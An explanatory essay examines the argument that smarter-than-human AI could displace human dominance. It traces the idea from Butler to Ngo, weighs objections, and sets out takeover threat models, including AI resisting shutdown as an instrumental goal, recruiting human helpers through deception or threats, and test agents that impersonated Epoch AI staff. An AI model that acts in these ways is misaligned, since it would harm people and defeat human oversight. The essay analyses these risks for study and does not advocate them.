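# The loss of human dominance to smarter-than-human AI, and the conditions for avoiding it

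## The claim and where it comes from

Some computer scientists and philosophers expect that artificial intelligence (AI) could end human control of the planet. They claim that once a system more intelligent than humans can act in the outside world, humans will no longer be the species that decides what happens on Earth. The idea is older than electronic computers and is now one of the main concerns of AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. To prevent this loss of control, people who accept the claim often propose careful research before anyone builds such a system, cooperation between those who could build it, and development slow enough to allow both.

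The claim is conditional. It leaves open when anyone will build a system of this kind, or whether anyone will.

### What the terms mean

Humans are dominant today in the sense that their decisions, more than those of any other agent, determine what happens on Earth, including to other species. This dominance is a matter of degree, and Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that even now human control over other species has limits. The most important human agents here are organised groups with technology, such as countries and companies, which Carlsmith also counts as human. Human dominance would therefore still hold if a handful of people ruled everyone else through obedient machines, though that world would be grim.

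A smarter-than-human system, or superintelligence, is an AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all the mental work that matters for getting things done, including science, strategy and persuasion. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has objected that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions and minds can't be ranked on a single scale. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, nobody could therefore call humans smarter than chimpanzees, yet their better memory has not protected chimpanzees from humans.

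Russell's reply works because the claim only requires AI to be superior in the abilities that confer power. Carlsmith builds this into his definition of "advanced capability", which an AI has if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion or military strategy. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, since a system could meet it and still be very bad at many other tasks.

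Acting in the world means having effects outside the computer that a system runs on. Those effects can travel through networks, money, people or machines, so a robot body isn't necessary. A chess program can beat every living player and still change nothing except the position on a board. An agent is a system that pursues goals by making plans and carrying them out. (AI textbooks often use the word more widely. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* has it cover anything that perceives and acts, which lets in thermostats.)

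In the same essay, Russell gives another reason why the move from the chessboard to the world matters. A programmer can state the object of chess completely, but outside the game people have very little chance of stating what they want completely and correctly, and a capable machine will pursue whatever they did state. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. A system whose goals or behaviour don't match is misaligned.

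### Losing dominance, losing power, dying out

Discussions of AI risk often fail to distinguish loss of dominance, disempowerment and extinction, which differ greatly in severity. Humans lose dominance when some other agent's decisions matter at least as much as theirs. They might still manage their own affairs, as a small country does beside a large one. Disempowerment goes further, because humans lose the ability to decide their own future. This can happen through takeover, in which AI systems seize control against human resistance or without human knowledge, or gradually, as people hand over decisions to machines until they make few themselves. Disempowerment need not lead to extinction, the death of all humans. Gorillas, for example, still exist despite having almost no say in their own future.

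Carlsmith separates these steps more carefully than most. One premise of his argument is that misaligned AI systems will permanently disempower more or less all of humanity. A separate premise is that this would be an existential catastrophe, by which he means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He worries about disempowerment that AI systems *impose* on people who have lost control of them, and does not assume that humans should always keep power. Someone could therefore accept the whole case for the loss of dominance and still dispute how bad it would be, since that depends on what the AI systems do once they are in power.

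### From Butler to Ngo

Russell, in his history of the idea, credits Richard Thornton, the editor of a religious journal, with raising it first. In 1847 Thornton attacked mechanical calculators and wondered whether such machines might one day find a way to remedy their own defects. Hardly anyone noticed, and the version that lasted came from Samuel Butler (1863), in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the *Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, signed "Cellarius".

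Butler asked what sort of creature would succeed man "in the supremacy of the earth", and answered that people were building it. His evidence was the progress from the lever to the steamship, which had taken far less time than the evolution of animals. He foresaw a kind of domestication, in which man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Man would probably be better off for it, because the machines would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. The letter is half a joke (it looks forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines"), and it is hard to know how much of it Butler believed. He ends by demanding that people destroy every machine at once, and says that if they can't, their servitude has already begun. Butler contributed the idea that a species can lose its supremacy through dependence, without a war or extinction.

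In two radio talks in 1951, Alan Turing, the founder of theoretical computer science, moved the discussion from Butler's steam engines to machines that think. Later writers have sometimes confused the two talks. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, which the Turing archive dates to 15 May, he suggested that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. He said that even if people kept it subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", people would feel greatly humbled as a species. He compared this prospect to being overtaken by the pig or the rat, but thought the danger from machines was much closer.

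Russell's essay credits that broadcast with the stronger and more famous sentence, that "we should have to expect the machines to take control", but the sentence comes from *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. In the talk, Turing refers to Butler's later novel *Erewhon*. He argues that machines would pull ahead because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, but the passage gives no reason why they would want control.

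In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described how machines could quickly leave human intelligence far behind. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Today it is usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster.

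Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need make. Some collections of his quotations stop there, but *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, also quotes the rest of the sentence, which adds the proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is circular, because Good counted on the machine to supply the method of control, but people could trust its answer only if it were already docile. He favoured building such a machine, and his paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on doing so early. But he had also written, in a 1959 lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, that the explosion might bring utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human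 beings.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, began his argument by comparing species. He wrote that humans owe their dominant position to somewhat cleverer brains, not to muscles or claws. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and human fate would come to depend on a machine superintelligence in the same way. He added that an unfriendly superintelligence, once it existed, would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences, so "we will only get one chance". He also named the one advantage that gorillas never had, which is that humans get to build the superintelligence.

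Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, used the same comparison to ask whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes machines with substantially greater intelligence. He called this the gorilla problem. He also explained why a machine would resist people, which Turing had not done. Even if it neither hates people nor loves life, a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot reach the objective while it is off. Staying on and acquiring resources are therefore instrumental goals, which an agent wants because they help with its other goals.

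In *AGI safety from first principles*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) called this the second species argument. Humans control the world more than other species do because intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If AI systems become better at both, and their goals don't include obeying humans, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo split the argument into four premises: people will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans; those systems will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; their goals will conflict with human ones; and the systems will gain control of humanity's future. Taking each premise as conditional on those before it, he has most confidence in the first and least in the second. Humans succeeded through a relentless drive to survive as well as through intelligence, and Ngo grants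 that his account of AI goals may rely too heavily on the human case.

The modern versions are weaker than the one-sentence claim. Butler thought no truly philosophic mind could doubt that machines would one day hold supremacy, but Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence "could" become very powerful and that controlling it looks quite difficult. Russell asks whether humans can stay in charge. Ngo defends only "a significant chance", and only "without a concerted effort to prevent it". The one-sentence claim uses an unqualified *will*, so it needs more support than Bostrom, Russell or Ngo set out to give.

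### The claim as a chain

That support has to come from four separate steps:

1. Greater intelligence gives greater power.
2. A computer system can turn that power into effects in the outside world.
3. The system would use those effects to take control, or humans would hand control over to it.
4. Humans could not take control back.

In an interview with *The Times* of London, which the NZ Herald republished as *Artificial intelligence*, Russell summarized what he took to be Turing's view as "Intelligence is power. Power is control." This summary leaves out most of what people disagree about. Even the step from intelligence to power depends on how intelligence is defined. In *Human Compatible*, Russell calls a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, which makes a more intelligent machine more effective almost by definition. Carlsmith means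 something narrower, a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, and expressly excludes success in achieving objectives. Under his definition, the link to power is an empirical claim that needs evidence. The usual evidence is the comparison between humans and other species, which Carlsmith himself calls "suggestive, but far from airtight".

AI could gain control by taking it or by being handed it, and the two routes need different evidence. Takeover requires an agent whose goals conflict with human ones. In Carlsmith's account it also requires strategic awareness, meaning that the system plans with a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over humans would bring about. Handover requires neither. People need only find, in case after case, that the machine decides better or more cheaply than they do. The argument that machines will never want power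 therefore addresses Turing's concern but not Butler's. Alignment also bears mainly on takeover, since a perfectly aligned system would not seize control but its users might still hand it over.

Without the last step, people could recover from the loss. Carlsmith contrasts a runaway AI system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't *trying* to spread. An agent that wanted to keep power would work against every attempt to remove it. If people had handed control over, the obstacle would be closer to the one Butler described, in that they could no longer manage without the machines.

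### The three conditions

Research, cooperation and slower development can help only if the outcome is avoidable. If greater intelligence led to rule by machines whatever people did beforehand, the only safeguard would be never to build the system, which is the reasoning behind Butler's demand. Russell rejects a ban, partly because AI could do so much good and partly because he doubts that anyone could enforce a ban on ideas that researchers work out on whiteboards around the world.

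The argument that humans can avoid losing dominance rests on Bostrom's remark that humans are the ones building the AI. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees did nothing intentional to steer human evolution, whereas humans will control many aspects of how they build and empower new agents, though that control may not be good enough. Ngo's conclusion comes closest to the three conditions. He concludes that whether misaligned systems gain control depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain them in use, and how well humans cooperate politically and economically.

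Bostrom opens his book with a fable about the difficulty of doing the research first. A flock of sparrows decides to find an owl's egg and raise an owl as a helper. One sparrow objects that they should learn to tame owls beforehand. Most of the flock flies off to search anyway, and the few who stay behind find it very hard to work out how to tame an owl without one to practise on. Some of the knowledge people need before building a superintelligence may likewise be available only from systems that come close to being one, which is a reason to approach it in small steps. Capability restraint is the general term for deliberately slowing, limiting or stopping the development of more capable AI, for instance by capping compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run their systems. Pacing, a term that came into use in 2026, means slowing the most advanced development without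 stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Either is hard for one developer to sustain while rivals carry on, which is why cooperation matters.

For most of its history the claim concerned machines that nobody knew how to build. Turing placed the danger somewhere within the next thousand years. Bostrom said in 2014 that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near, and Russell in 2019 thought it quite unlikely that anyone would build such machines within a few years. In December 2026 AI agents plan and carry out tasks for long stretches without a person directing each step. They are not superintelligent, but Good's argument began from the observation that designing machines is itself intellectual work, and AI companies have started giving these agents part of the research that produces the next AI systems.

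## Why humans dominate other species, and whether greater intelligence would displace them

The first step in the argument is that greater intelligence leads to greater power. The main evidence for this is that humans dominate other animals. The strength of that evidence depends on how large the human advantage is and what produced it.

### How large the advantage is

Humans make up 36% of the world's mammals by biomass, the total weight of all living members of a group. Their livestock and pets make up another 59% and wild mammals only 5%, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). The world's dogs alone weigh about as much as its wild land mammals. These figures update a widely quoted estimate by Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), reproduced in the blog post *Statistics to open your eyes* (2019), of about 0.06 gigatonnes of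 carbon for humans, 0.1 for livestock and 0.007 for wild mammals. The proportions are nearly the same, although researchers have population counts for only about 6% of wild land mammal species and must use models to estimate the rest.

Much of the change is recent. In 1850, wild mammals still made up around half of all mammal biomass, according to Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025). The total weight of mammals has roughly quadrupled since then, because fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser and better crops made it possible to feed far more people and cattle.

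But humans were already remaking animal life in the Stone Age. Andermann, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*, applied statistical models to 126,000 years of fossils. They found that human population size predicts mammal extinctions with 96% accuracy, while past climate predicts them no better than chance. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (2023) uses genetic evidence to reconstruct the population histories of 139 surviving large species, and finds that the populations of 91% of them declined. The declines spread to every landmass between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, a pattern that the expansion of *Homo sapiens* explains better than climate does. Large animals lost an estimated 92–95% of their total biomass over the past 50,000 years. Such estimates are rough because nobody knows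 how many animals there were before humans spread. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that people who cite figures for these early populations usually ignore how uncertain the figures are.

Cattle are numerous because people chose to breed them, but Stone Age hunters probably didn't intend to wipe out any species. The extinctions took so many generations that the hunters may not have noticed they were causing them. Other animals therefore lost most of what they had to a more capable species that hadn't planned to take it.

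Human dominance also has limits that the mammal figures don't show. Humans make up only 0.01% of all life by weight, according to Our World in Data's *Humans make up just 0.01% of Earth's life*, and bacteria outweigh them more than a thousandfold. People can kill bacteria in a wound or a water supply, but they don't control whether bacteria in general survive. They have the most control over large animals that need the same land they do.

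### Brains, culture or both

The simplest explanation for human dominance is that humans have better brains. In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2015) argues for another explanation, that humans learn from each other so well that skills and tools accumulate over generations, until people routinely use techniques that none of them could have invented alone.

The timing supports Henrich's explanation. Since 1850, wild mammals have fallen from half of total mammal biomass to a twentieth. Technology and organisation changed enough in that time to explain the fall, but human brains cannot have. *Homo sapiens* also existed for some 290,000 years before anyone farmed. Carlsmith, citing Henrich, adds that a single human without help or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

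Brains still matter, because chimpanzees also live in groups and learn from each other but have never built up anything like a technology. The effects of brains and culture are also hard to separate. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) describes a hypothesis that primate brains grew mainly to manage complicated social relationships. Culture then changed the body. According to *Limits to Learning*, an essay that applies cultural evolution to AI, muscles weakened as tools took over the heavy work, and the whites of the eyes became prominent as it grew more important for learners to see where skilled people were looking.

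Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, takes the collective view further. In a talk covered by the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he argued that collective systems have been superintelligent for thousands of years. No individual could build Tokyo, but Carlsmith points out that companies and countries are still limited by the abilities of the people in them and guided in important ways by human values. An organisation staffed entirely by AI systems would be restrained by neither human abilities nor human values.

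If culture explains most of human power, a single highly intelligent machine that learned nothing from others would pose little threat to human dominance. AI systems that learn from people and from each other, keep what they learn and work together would be much more dangerous.

### The second species argument and its objections

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page by Katja Grace and colleagues ("x-risk" means existential risk), gives three premises. The first is that humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities, so when people and animals want the same land, people get it. The second, drawn from the first, is that if another "species" with abilities superior to ours appears, humans will lose control of the future, and the future will lose most of its value. The third is that AI will be that species. The evidence about animals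 bears only on the loss of control, not on the loss of value.

Most objections are to the opening premise. Across most of the animal kingdom, more intelligent species do not control less intelligent ones. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate. AI Impacts adds that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't seem to have dominated them in any sense.

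A defender of the analogy can reply that elephants and moths rarely want the same things, and that intelligence confers dominance only when it produces technology and large-scale cooperation. Humans are the only species to have crossed that threshold, and the machines I. J. Good and Bostrom describe would be far past it too. This reply is plausible, but it weakens the analogy. If human power came from crossing a threshold, the human example is little evidence of what happens when both sides have crossed it and one is smarter. AI systems might dominate humans as humans dominate chimpanzees, or they might be smarter than humans without dominating them, as chimpanzees are with mice.

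AI Impacts also gives the example of the calculator, which is better than any human at arithmetic but has no power over humans. This objection is easier to answer, because Carlsmith does not count arithmetic among the abilities that confer power.

The untaught human who does worse than a chimpanzee is a better objection, since it suggests that raw brainpower achieves little by itself. But developers train language models on an enormous quantity of human writing, so the models start with a large part of what human culture has accumulated. What they lack includes skills that nobody has written down. The economics writer Noah Smith, in his newsletter Noahpinion (2026), gives the example of the German firm Zeiss, which makes mirrors for chipmaking machines so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Nobody at Zeiss can write down how to make them,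 because the skill consists of countless small tricks spread among many employees. Smith expects that AI could pick up this sort of knowledge quickly from cameras, gloves and sensors in factories, though someone would have to install the sensors first.

Carlsmith gives more weight to the fact that humans will design AI, whereas apes did not design humans. This difference does not weaken the link between intelligence and power, and it helps only if people can reliably give a more powerful system goals they find acceptable. On this point, he finds the comparison between evolution and current machine learning "somewhat sobering".

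### Whether intelligence helps a species survive

Klotz, a researcher at the Hochschule der Medien in Stuttgart, doubts the second species argument's assumption that general intelligence is a great asset. He measures success by how long a lineage lasts. Cyanobacteria have existed for around three billion years and horseshoe crabs for more than 450 million, both without general intelligence, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000. Small bodies, varied diets and burrowing helped animals survive the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs, but palaeontologists have not identified brain size as a factor. Klotz also cites a 2016 study which found that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and bear smaller litters.

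Klotz's most original point is that general intelligence seems to be the only biological strategy that endangers the species that has it. Humans took about 10,000 years to get from farming to nuclear weapons, while horseshoe crabs have never threatened their own survival. Klotz argues that the danger comes from intelligence itself, because it lets those who have it change their environment faster than they can predict the results. He concludes that even a well-aligned general AI would pose the same danger.

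Klotz's comparison is less fair than it looks, because it sets one species against whole groups, such as sharks, whose species have replaced one another over hundreds of millions of years. Mammals, the comparable group for humans, have lasted far longer than 300,000 years. The great extinctions also cannot show how a generally intelligent species would fare, since none existed during them. Klotz concedes that a sufficiently advanced intelligence might deflect an asteroid, though he regards this as speculation.

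Klotz accepts that humans are ecologically dominant and that general intelligence gives extraordinary power to achieve ends other than survival. Even if he is right about survival, a superintelligence that was bound to destroy itself could still displace humans first.

### Tools, institutions and "normal technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the fullest alternative account of where human power comes from. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject treating it as a separate species. They call AI "normal" but still expect it to transform the economy over several decades.

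Like Kevin Kelly, Narayanan and Kapoor consider intelligence too poorly defined for ranking species. They focus instead on power, "the ability to modify one's environment". In their view, biology does not fix human ability. People today can do things that people on the prehistoric savanna could not because they have mastered better tools. AI is another such tool, and improving it makes the people who use it more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people acting with its help.

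Narayanan and Kapoor also think there are few tasks at which a machine could far outperform people. In slides with the same title as the essay, Narayanan distinguishes three limits on human performance. Chess players are limited by computation, so a fast machine can easily beat them. Writers are limited by the task itself, and medical researchers by what nobody yet knows. Extra computation would help much less with the last two limits, and Narayanan's thesis is that "most tasks aren't like chess". The essay makes the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that much of the remaining error in areas like these comes from chance, and that human performance is already close to the limit.

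The argument also relies on institutions, because a new AI model changes little until companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Factories went through the same process with electricity. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits on the power of AI systems are, and should be, external to those systems. An AI that improved its own design would still face those limits.

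Events up to 2026 give this account some support. Smith considers AI models already smarter than people in most respects, yet finds that daily life, employment and productivity growth have changed little. The large gain in capability has so far only slightly changed who makes decisions, but it has had little time to do more, and users direct most of these systems closely.

The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) grants that institutions adopt new technology slowly, but argues that this reveals little about the technology itself. Its more important argument is that whatever made humans powerful need not be unique to them. AI systems already use tools, can absorb the work of other minds more literally than a person can, and can hire both people and other AI systems. If so, treating "people plus AI" as a single unit is misleading, because it credits people with every improvement in AI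 even if they contribute nothing.

Chess shows how this can happen. After IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, he promoted teams of one human and one computer, and argued for years that they could beat the strongest computer playing alone. According to the reply, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a chess player can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they attribute this to speed.

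The reply gives protein structure prediction as a case where speed was not the obstacle. Human researchers had stalled at about 40% accuracy, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. Another case comes from mathematics, where Smith mentions an AI model's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for 87 years. These results show that people can be far from the limit without knowing it. They don't refute the claim about most tasks, because AlphaFold could learn from many structures that laboratories had already measured, and a mathematician can check a proof without running an experiment.

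The evidence on the two predictions is mixed, and the one about forecasting is more likely to fail soon. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that language models had overtaken the median member of the public at forecasting but still trailed the best human forecasters by about 20%, a gap that the Forecasting Research Institute's trend line closes in mid-2027. The paper also cites a 2025 experiment on persuasion, in which GPT-4 usually out-argued people in one-to-one debates when it could tailor its arguments to its opponent. Someone who loses a debate gives up nothing, so the experiment doesn't test whether AI can talk people into harming their own interests.

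Power and intelligence also do not always go together among humans. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, remarks that if intelligence were the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. The reply is that although the most powerful people are not the cleverest, they hire clever people, such as physicists. On this view, power requires access to intelligence as well as other things, such as goals and nerve. An AI system would have the intelligence itself, and its users would supply the goals.

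Writers on AI still disagree about where its limits are. Scott Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, expects recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce models so capable that any list of things AI can't do becomes irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design does not remove external bottlenecks. Both sides could be partly right. Self-improvement would remove limits that come from an AI system's own shortcomings, such as poor planning, but it would not by itself provide laboratory results, legal permission or customers. These external limits protect human dominance for as long as people keep them in place and the system can't get round them.

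### Why human ability is probably no ceiling

This matters mainly if intelligence can go well beyond the human level. Carlsmith thinks it very likely can, because the brain evolved under constraints that don't apply to computers. His figures, some of which come from Bostrom, compare brains with computers.

| | Human brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of operation | At most some hundreds of firings a second per neuron | About 2 billion cycles a second |
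| Signal speed | At most some hundreds of metres a second | 300 million metres a second, over optical links |
| Size | Must fit inside a skull | Can fill a warehouse |
| Copying | No known method | Far easier to duplicate and edit |

Computer chips operate at about ten million times the rate of neurons, and their signals can travel about a million times faster. Computers also don't tire after hours of work or decay over decades, and one machine can transfer its stored information directly to another.

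We can conclude from these numbers that the brain's limits are not laws of physics, but not that a computer thinks ten million times faster than a person. A clock cycle is one small step in a calculation, whereas the brain has billions of neurons working at once, each with 1,000 to 10,000 connections on average, based on Carlsmith's estimates of neurons and synapses. The brain runs on about 20 watts. Ordinary computers have run at billions of cycles a second since the early 2000s. That was fast enough to hold a sensible conversation, but for most of that time they couldn't, because nobody had yet written or trained the right software.

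The figures also don't measure how much there is to gain from more intelligence. François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Smith quotes, compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder". Once the ball is nearly spherical, further improvement is marginal. Chollet grants that machines will have more speed and memory, but says people can get much of the same benefit from computers and written records. Smith adds that data about the world are finite, and that in chaotic systems a tiny measurement error soon ruins any prediction. He thinks machines may never be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs.

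But a limit on individual cleverness would not limit AI's power. Smith argues that AI would still have the ordinary advantages of a computer, since people can make more of it at will and it can handle more data than any group of people can share by talking. He suspects that machines could use some patterns in nature and society that are too diffuse for humans to grasp or explain. Human language may be one, since linguists never reduced it to simple laws, yet language models produce it fluently.

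*Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that intelligence isn't a single quantity and that gains in it may not always bring gains in power. But it argues that any such limits need not fall close to the human level. This seems right about individual brains, which were limited by the size of the birth canal and the food available. It is less clear for large groups of people with good tools, which is the comparison that Chollet, Narayanan and Kapoor care about.

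### Conquest by small groups

Comparisons between species involve differences so large that they can't show how much of an advantage is enough. History offers some smaller ones. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, looked at three Europeans who beat much larger powers in the early sixteenth century. (He later became an author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress.)

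Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. He took the emperor hostage, lost the capital to an uprising, and recaptured it in 1521. Francisco Pizarro set out against the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and also began by seizing the emperor. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had carried out a Portuguese plan to capture strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, though some of his opponents had more cannons than he did.

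Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He suggests that the conquest required skill in strategy and diplomacy as well as better weapons, and that the Europeans had gained this skill from earlier conquests. They knew when they could break a promise, and their opponents often misjudged them.

Disease and local allies may also help explain these conquests. Smallpox killed many people on every side during the war in Mexico, and Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. After readers raised this point, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew that limit after reading three long histories. His best evidence for withdrawing it is Afonso's campaign, which involved neither plague nor civil war, but Afonso was taking ports and did not try to conquer whole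 empires.

All three relied on allies. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors. Many of these allies resented Aztec rule. Afterwards the Spanish broke their treaties with the allies and subjugated them as well.

The conquerors and the conquered had the same kind of brain, so these cases are not evidence that intelligence brings power, and if anything they fit the view that tools and accumulated experience do. They also suggest that the advantage need not be overwhelming. Kokotajlo infers that an AI system might not need godlike technology or irresistible powers of persuasion, and that a takeover could look like a war between two groups of people, one of them advised by AI systems that end up in charge. Cortés would have had little chance without the Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs, so division among the defenders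 is as important as the attacker's strength.

Kokotajlo is not a historian, and he says the cases don't prove anything about AI. He rejects the charge that he picked only successes, arguing that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and that there was no other region like the Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed. More basically, Cortés arrived with soldiers, horses and guns, whereas an AI system would first have to get people or machines to act for it.

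## How a computer system could gain power in the outside world

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes in *The Adolescence of Technology* the kind of AI system that could soon have large effects on the world. It exists only on computers, but through them it can operate tools, robots and laboratory equipment, and millions of copies can run at once. Amodei expects it to work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, but says it may be slowed by waiting for the physical world to respond.

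### The channels

In 2026, AI agents can already find and exploit weaknesses in other people's computer systems without a person directing them, as OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, learned in July. In October, agents that an outside firm was testing probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, and impersonated its staff. They reached no private data, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A successful break-in gives an AI system information, passwords and the use of someone else's computers. But people still house those computers and supply their electricity, and they can disconnect a machine once they know something is wrong.

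An AI system could use money to get what it can't make itself. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, pointed out in his blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that an AI could sign an agreement digitally and pay by bank transfer or cryptocurrency. It could earn the money by research or trading. *Machine Economy Rising* (2026), a PitchBook report for investors, describes trade between agents as a market that is only starting to form. Agents are cheap, but they can't yet do everything an employee does. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its office, including the two that lead its own capability index, and none met its standard for staff. An AI system would also need a person or a company to legally own whatever it bought.

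The most versatile way for an AI system to act in the outside world is through people, who can rent buildings, carry parcels or give orders to others. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could recruit helpers by deceiving them, threatening them, or truthfully promising to treat them well once the AI is in charge. AI agents can already write a plausible message to a stranger and offer to pay, but they can't make the stranger cooperate, and each extra helper might go to the police.

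In laboratories, AI can propose experiments, analyse the results and run any instrument that takes instructions from a computer. Much of the remaining work is manual, such as preparing samples and repairing equipment, and drug trials need patients. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, researchers at the institute Forethought, predict that AI will speed up progress most where reasoning or simulation is enough, as in mathematics, and much less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics. Drug development is so slow that Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) estimated that any drug approved through clinical trials by 2030 was already in development.

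Robots would let an AI system act physically without relying on people, but there are few useful ones. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, mostly for research or marketing, because most humanoids can't yet do much real work. Manufacturers also made 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots, most of which were vacuum cleaners. Drones are the most worrying, because an AI system that controlled enough of them could defend territory.

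### The argument from numbers

Bostrom and others imagined a machine clever enough to invent weapons nobody had thought of. Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people, if there were enough copies of it. He asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks this should worry anyone, and that a large population of AI systems without bodies should worry them just as much.

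The numbers come from the fact that training an AI model takes far more computation than running it, so whoever has the computers to train one can also run a great many copies. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much compute human-level AI might need. He supposed that training would take 10<sup>30</sup> calculations and that running one copy would take 10<sup>14</sup> a second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run some 300 million copies for a year each, equal in number to about 6% of the world's working-age population.

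Karnofsky assumed that this system would arrive around 2036 and could do anything a person working remotely can do. His estimate of the number of copies depends heavily on how much compute each copy needs, for which he used a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. If each copy needed a hundred times as much compute as he assumed, there would be 3 million copies.

The same division can now be done with figures for real hardware. In 2025 Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* put the computing power OpenAI had for running its models at the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit. Epoch used this figure and ChatGPT's message traffic to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 model could produce about 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day.

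It is hard to decide how many tokens amount to a day's work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person one hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch combined the two methods into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

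At that rate, each H100 supports about 15 digital workers. In January 2026 the world had AI chips equal to more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, so these chips could have run about 220 million digital workers. This assumes that every AI chip runs only a model like GPT-5, at the efficiency Epoch assumed for OpenAI. The estimate is as uncertain as the previous one, with a range from about 12 million to more than 9 billion.

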